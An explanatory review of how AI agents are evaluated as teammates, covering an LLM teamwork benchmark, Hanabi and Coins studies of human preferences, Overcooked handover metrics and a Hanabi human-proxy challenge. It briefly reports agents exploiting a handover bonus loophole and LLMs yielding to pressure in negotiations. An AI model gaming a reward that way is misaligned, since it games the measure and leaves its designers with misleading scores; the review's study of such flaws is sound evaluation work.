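*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the newest from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 240 teamwork tasks. Each model joined a team of other language models and one scripted teammate that caused a problem, such as pushing for an unsafe shortcut or going quiet while holding a key fact. To separate teamwork from ability, the researchers counted only tasks that the model could solve alone when it had all the information.

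Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 82.2 out of 100 at high reasoning effort. The leading models nearly always refused unsafe shortcuts, but they gave way in ordinary disagreements. In one task, two groups of campers divide food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best joint split, worth 39 points in total. When the other group's leader threatened to walk away, the model accepted a split worth 37. Across such tasks, the leading models reached the best joint deal in only 14 per cent of runs. The deals they reached were still worth 95 per cent of the maximum on average, so the team usually lost little when the models gave way.

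Models often failed to help because they hadn't noticed that anyone needed help. In a closer study of six models, they missed the need in 88 of 91 failures to take the initiative. When they noticed it, they nearly always acted. Three of these models took the initiative in 92 per cent of runs on a quiet day but only 72 per cent when they had plenty of work of their own.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues also compare the models with people, using results from the studies on which some of the tasks are based. People had reached the best joint deal in only one of 13 negotiations, while the leading models reached it in 24 per cent of runs. These results are not directly comparable, because the people bargained for their own points while the models aimed for the best total. Another comparison uses a survey in which 79 per cent of 1,013 nurses and doctors said they would object if a doctor pushed for a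 risky procedure. The survey respondents only predicted what they would do, whereas the models had to object during a simulated conversation.

No person worked with a model in any of these tasks, which matters most where the teammate's behaviour decides the result. In a puzzle about who caused a car crash, 93 per cent of human groups had found the right driver, and every leading model did so when its teammates were helpful. When the scripted teammate became upset and stopped talking, the 18 models found the right driver in only 20 per cent of runs. The script can't show whether a real colleague would have recovered sooner or left altogether.

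## Scores, people's judgements and simulated humans as measures

Tests without people are cheap, and they are good enough for choosing between agents if they rank them roughly as people would. But people can rank agents by the score they reach with each one or by which one they would rather play with. These two rankings can differ even in Hanabi, where the team's only goal is a high score.

### Similar scores, different opinions

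Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared two agents built by other researchers. SmartBot follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The other was a version of Other-Play, which shuffles the colours during training and had the best published score with unfamiliar programs. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

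Twenty-nine adults each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = .71), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and thought it more reliable and the better player. Only the question about mental effort showed no clear difference between the agents, and some people had made little effort with Other-Play because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

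With 87 games per agent, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the scores were equal. SmartBot's true average could have been a point or two higher. That would not explain the preference, though, because people who did much better with Other-Play rejected it too. Three participants reached 24 of the 25 points with it, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Their totals over three games were:

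| Participant | With Other-Play | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced at Hanabi rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognise typical situations and rely on what a move usually means in them. This knowledge helps little with a partner whose moves follow no familiar pattern.

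### Eight bots and 241 people

The same researchers ran a larger study for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, published in 2025. Each of 241 participants played four Hanabi games with each of two bots, chosen at random from a set of eight. The first game with each bot was practice. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner that scored well.

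After playing with each bot, people rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions". The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating, with a stated range of 0 to 35. They had also measured all the bots in games without people. The table leaves out one bot, the rule-based HolmesBot, and describes the ratings in words because the paper shows them only in a chart.

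| Bot | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods | People's teamwork ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 | High (all three levels as a group) |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 | |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 | |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 | Low |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 | Low |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | – | 10.4 | Similar to Other-Play |
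| Random moves | 1.2 | – | 1.6 | Lowest |

Off-belief agents, which learn to read hints literally before adding conventions, received some of the highest ratings, so a learned agent can be a popular Hanabi partner, which the 2021 study had left in doubt. Other-Play and Any-Play (a method that trains with varied partners, much like fictitious co-play) scored highest when paired with programs made by other methods but were unpopular with people. Several of those programs were versions of SAD, the method Other-Play builds on, which may have helped Other-Play's score.

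People in the 2021 study clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, while those in the 2025 study rated the two similarly. The 2025 paper wrongly presents its result as agreeing with the earlier one. A likely explanation for the difference is the players' experience. Novices in the 2021 study rated the two agents about equally, and the 2025 study probably had fewer keen Hanabi players because it recruited mostly from a university's general pool of volunteers.

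### What predicted the ratings

The researchers then correlated each measure with the teamwork ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean the measure predicted the ratings perfectly, and 0 would mean it did not predict them at all. The bot that moved at random had extreme values on many measures, so the second column leaves it out.

| Measure | All eight bots | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
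| Score the person reached with the bot | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the bot's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Link between one player's action and the partner's next | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

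Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a measure accounts for. The best measure in the second column accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the score with people accounts for 4 per cent. The table leaves out most of what made people like or dislike a bot.

The paper emphasizes that a bot's scores with other programs predicted its ratings better than its scores with people did. Without the random bot, the figures are 0.23 and 0.20, and the 0.23 covers only the five learned bots. The measures from games between programs also have only one value per bot, however many people played with it. That leaves seven values without the random bot, so any property that the popular bots happen to share will seem to predict popularity. For instance, the three off-belief agents have the most varied actions of the seven, which may be the only reason variety correlates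 with the ratings. The link between one player's action and the next has the same weakness, and the researchers fitted a curve to it instead of a straight line, so the 0.33 does not mean that a stronger link is better.

People could also press a button whenever their partner made a "questionable" move, which gives more direct evidence. When they pressed it after the bot played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable 43 per cent of the time, and when they pressed it after a discard, the card was already known to be playable 13 per cent of the time. In games between programs, excluding the random bot, each kind of mistake made up about 1 per cent of moves or less, so people evidently notice these mistakes and hold them against a partner.

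The paper estimates that the teamwork rating drops by 9 points for each additional percentage point of playable cards discarded. This is an extrapolation, because the seven bots' rates ranged only from 0 to 0.5 per cent. Still, a designer can add a training goal of avoiding obvious blunders without any human data. However, some moves only look like blunders. A move that sacrifices something now for a better position later may raise the score but reduce the partner's trust in the agent.

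### Questionnaires and the choice to play alone

Most researchers write their own questions, which makes ratings as hard to compare across studies as raw Overcooked scores. To address this, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two general questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. One covers the partner's behaviour during a single task, such as whether it made its aims clear, and the other covers the feeling of being a team, including what the person contributed. In one of three studies, 94 students played two Hanabi games each with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Across the studies, the questionnaires distinguished between better and worse partners.

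After the games but before they answered, the students learned whether their partner had been a person or an agent. Their answers may therefore reflect their opinion of machines in general as well as of the partner, which matters most when comparing agents with people. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, so it was not a strong example of its kind.

People may say they like a partner out of politeness, or because they guess what the researcher hopes to hear. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, therefore also gave people the chance to leave their partner. Their three studies had 501 participants and used Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Coins, unlike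 Hanabi, is not a common-payoff game. Both players do best overall if each collects only their own colour, but each can gain in the short run by taking every coin.

Psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on two qualities: warmth, meaning whether the stranger's intentions are good, and competence, meaning whether the stranger can carry them out. McKee and colleagues built four agents to vary the two separately. Two agents learned to maximise only their own reward, and two gave the other player's reward equal weight. Taking the wrong coin earns an agent 1 but loses the other player 2, so it was worth −1 to the second pair, and they learned to leave it. The researchers then made one agent of each pair clumsy by replacing half its moves with random ones.

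In the first study, 101 people played with all four agents. They rated the considerate agents as much warmer and the steady agents as more competent. They preferred both considerate agents, even the clumsy one, to either selfish agent. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, presumably because it took fewer of their coins.

In the third study, each of 301 people played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. The choice affected their pay. Their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than the score did, as impressions had predicted stated preferences in the first study. However, each person reported their impressions and made the choice within minutes. Someone who had already decided to play alone may have called the agent cold for that reason, so the result doesn't prove that making an agent seem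 warmer would make people keep playing with it.

In a common-payoff game, the agent has no selfish reward, but people may still judge its intentions. If the agent doesn't respond to a player's hints, the player might conclude that it doesn't care, when it is actually using a different convention.

### A player's own goals

Using a team score as the measure also assumes that everyone wants the same thing from the game. In Honor of Kings, a video game in which two teams fight for control of a map, a player may want both to win and to play a large part in the win. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) trained agents to help players with such personal goals while keeping the agents' ability to win.

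The method starts with an agent that plays only for its own objectives, and estimates how far a person gets towards their goals with this agent as a teammate. This is the baseline. A second network estimates how much more the person could achieve with effective help. The agent then continues training on the sum of two signals, its original one and one based on the person's gain:

agent's own advantage + advantage from the person's gain over the baseline

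An "advantage" here is how much better an action turns out than the agent expected. Suppose a player usually reaches 5 of their goals in a game and reaches 7 with the agent's help. The gain is 2, so the agent gets no credit for the 5 goals the player would have reached anyway.

In tests with real players, the new agents did better on objective measures, and players preferred them. Measurement is still a problem with this approach, because someone has to list the goals and turn them into numbers. But unlike a single team score, it can account for two players who want different things from the same teammate.

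### Counting useful handovers

A good team score also may not show how much each player cooperated. One cook may do all the adjusting, or two cooks may each make soup and ignore the other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called constructive interdependence, which counts how often one player's action enables a useful action by the other.

They describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, the facts it makes true. Suppose player j acts at time t and player i acts k steps later. The two actions are interdependent if

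effects of j's action at t ⊆ preconditions of i's action at t + k

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The pair counts as constructive if it meets two more conditions. The object that changes hands has to end up as part of the goal, such as a finished soup. It also must not travel in a loop: the giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

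Take a person who puts an onion on the counter at step 10. The effect is "onion on counter". At step 14, the agent picks up the onion, which has "onion on counter" as its precondition. What happens next decides whether this counts:

| What happens to the onion | Constructive interdependence |
|---|---|
| The agent puts it in a pot and the soup is finished | 1 |
| The agent puts it back and the person picks it up again | 0 |
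| The agent is still holding it when time runs out | 0 |

The rule against loops closes the loophole that agents exploited for the handover bonus in the Pipeline kitchen.

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents that had trained with varied partners. They ran a pilot with five people, then a main study with 31. They used Counter Circuit, where each cook can make soup alone, and Forced Coordination, where neither can. The table gives the averages.

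| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive handovers | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 57 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 44 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 61 | 12.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 23 | 1.0 | 35 | 7.1 |

Points and handovers were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). COLE and its partners scored the most in Counter Circuit but made only about one useful handover for every two soups.

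The first correlation is less informative than it looks. Each soup earns 20 points, and dividing the scores by 20 shows that every agent in Forced Coordination averaged almost exactly four handovers per soup (three onions and a dish). The layout makes these handovers necessary, so counting them is nearly the same as counting soups, and the measure adds information only where cooperation is optional.

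In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP agents both scored 120 points when they played with copies of themselves, but COLE made 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP made 1.8. People tried to start handovers that the agents ignored. Depending on the agent, 70 to 98 per cent of the onions that people offered did not lead to a handover. These percentages may exaggerate the problem, because any onion on the counter counts as an offer, including one that a player put down to free their hands.

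Two cooks can cooperate without handing anything over, by dividing the pots and staying out of each other's way, so a low count of handovers isn't always a failure. In Counter Circuit, though, passing onions across the counter saves time, so the low counts there do suggest lost points. Biswas and colleagues did not check whether people preferred the agents that accepted more handovers.

They tried using the measure as a training reward, adding 0.3 times the number of constructive interdependencies to the ordinary reward. Three of the methods then produced agents with more handovers and about the same score. No people played with these agents.

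### Simulated players behind a server

Testing an agent with human proxies, or simulated humans, is a compromise between testing it with other programs and testing it with people. When each research group builds its own proxies, the results are hard to compare, and a group that has a proxy on its own computer can tune an agent to it. Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge in 2025 to prevent both problems.

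The challenge keeps four Hanabi proxies on a server, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. To test an agent, researchers register the experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The result goes on a public leaderboard. Researchers can train agents on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games from hanab.live, but not with the proxies or on the remaining data, which come to more than 140,000 games.

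Each proxy is a clone of human players that has improved through self-play. This second stage of training reduces

(1 − λ) · L + λ · Σ clone(a) log( clone(a) / proxy(a) )

where L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the proxy plays better. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the clone as the reference. It becomes large if the proxy stops making a move that the clone makes often, so the proxy can fix its blunders but cannot easily drop a human habit.

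Dizdarević and colleagues checked the result in three ways. First, they paired the proxies with the clones. These pairs would have failed if self-play had replaced the human conventions. Instead, they either did very well or lost all their lives, which suggests that the clones were fragile, not that the conventions clashed. Second, they compared the proxies' choices with human moves that neither the clones nor the proxies had trained on. In two-player games, the human's move was one of the proxy's top two choices 82 per cent of the time. Third, they compared playing styles. People gave a hint on 47 per cent of the turns when they could, and the two-player proxies did so on 45 and 48 per cent. People and proxies also had nearly the same amount of information about the cards they played.

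All three checks use the same collection of games, which seems to overstate how well people usually play. The released two-player games average 23.4 points and none scored below 13, whereas Kantack cites an average of 17 for pairs on the same website. A proxy trained on strong, completed games can help researchers predict how an agent will do with skilled players who follow the site's conventions, but it is much less useful for predicting how the agent will do with a beginner.

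The first results are the average and median scores with the proxies. A median well above the average means the agent usually did well but sometimes lost all its lives and scored 0.

| Agent | Two players: average | Median | Three players: average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.0 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 | 20 | 11.9 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 16 | 11.6 | 6 |
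| Other-Play | 13.9 | 19 | 12.9 | 18 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.8 | 15 | 14.0 | 16 |
| Plain self-play | 10.2 | 14 | 6.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | 0 | 14.6 | 18 |
| Plain clone | 2.1 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each setting and had no training in Hanabi. Newer models may do better.

With two players, off-belief learning came first without using any human data, but human data may still be useful. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a best response to a clone that had learned from the full collection of games, and this agent averaged 22.6 points, more than the off-belief agent. However, the proxies had learned from the same games as the clone, which gave the agent the same kind of advantage that the human-aware agent of Carroll and colleagues had with its proxy.

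In the challenge's optional second part, agents predict human players' moves in unseen games. The plain clone predicted best of the agents in the table, although it was the worst partner. The best response to a clone was among the worst predictors but the second-best partner in two-player games. Predicting what a person would do in a situation is a different skill from reaching situations where the agent and the person can succeed together.

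Off-belief agents did better than Other-Play with the human proxies, and the 241 people also rated them higher, but Other-Play did better in cross-play with other methods. That is some reason to trust a good human proxy more than a pool of programs, but it is a single comparison, and no published test has yet had people play with the proxies to judge how human they seem.

### Does cross-play depend on the code?

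Another, more modest use of cross-play is to check whether developers who apply the same method separately would end up with compatible agents. Researchers usually vary only the random seed, but separate developers would also write different programs, so the usual test could be too easy.

Wolski and colleagues examined this in August 2026 with Other-Play and the cooperative game Yokai. They made 22 versions of the training program, which differed in details such as the type and depth of the neural network, its starting weights, and how the size of the learning steps changed over time. They trained 176 agents, using eight seeds per version. They dropped 11 versions whose agents could not play well even with themselves.

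Agents averaged 4.89 points when paired with agents from the same version of the code (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 when paired with agents from a different version (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the code made no visible difference to the scores, so the usual test seems adequate for this method and game.

One team made the 22 versions by varying a list of known settings. Teams working only from a written description might also misunderstand it, and this experiment would not detect the effect of such misunderstandings. The result also applies only to the half of the versions that learned the game.

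The experiment also showed how a few bad runs can distort a cross-play average. In one version, three of the eight agents were much weaker than the rest. If all eight play one another, there are 28 pairs, and 18 of them include at least one weak agent. An average over all 28 reflects the three failures more than the method. Wolski and colleagues also point out that such pairs are not independent, because each agent appears in seven of them. They used each agent in only one pair when they estimated the uncertainty.

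None of this concerns people. Other-Play did well on this test, and it was also the agent that experienced Hanabi players disliked so strongly.

### Weaknesses of studies with people

Most studies with people are too small to give precise results. In the test of Other-Play by Hu and colleagues, the average for 20 people had a standard error of 1.23 points, so individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5.5. When scores vary this much and each agent plays with a separate group of people, an experiment needs about 50 games per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference, and about 470 to have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference. Fewer games are enough if everyone plays with both agents and the analysis compares each person's two sets of scores. But ten games from one person provide less information than one game from each of ten people,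 and several of the Overcooked studies treated the two as equal.

Many participants are also new to the game. In the study of handovers, 23 of the 36 people recruited had never played Overcooked. In the 2021 Hanabi study, people scored more in their second set of three games than in their first (p = .009), so they were still learning while they judged the agents. Beginners may blame themselves for a failure that experts would blame on the agent. This can change the ranking, as it did when experts rejected an agent that novices found acceptable. A study of beginners is still useful for a product that beginners will use, but it can't show how people would judge an agent after working with it for months.

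The choice of layout can change the ranking too. When Biswas and colleagues had people play with four agents, HSP came third in Counter Circuit and first in Forced Coordination. Several of the studies used just two layouts. Researchers have also trained and tested agents on the same five layouts since 2019, so they can unintentionally tailor their methods to these layouts over the years.

Most of the comparisons come from people who invented one of the methods, and their method usually wins. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know how to get good results from their own method, have less time to tune the others, and are more likely to publish a method that wins. The 2021 Hanabi study is a useful exception because its researchers had built neither agent and reported a result that contradicted their hypothesis. The Hanabi challenge's rules, which require advance registration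 and allow a single run, would work just as well for games with people if someone other than the inventors recruited the players and every group supplied its own trained agent.
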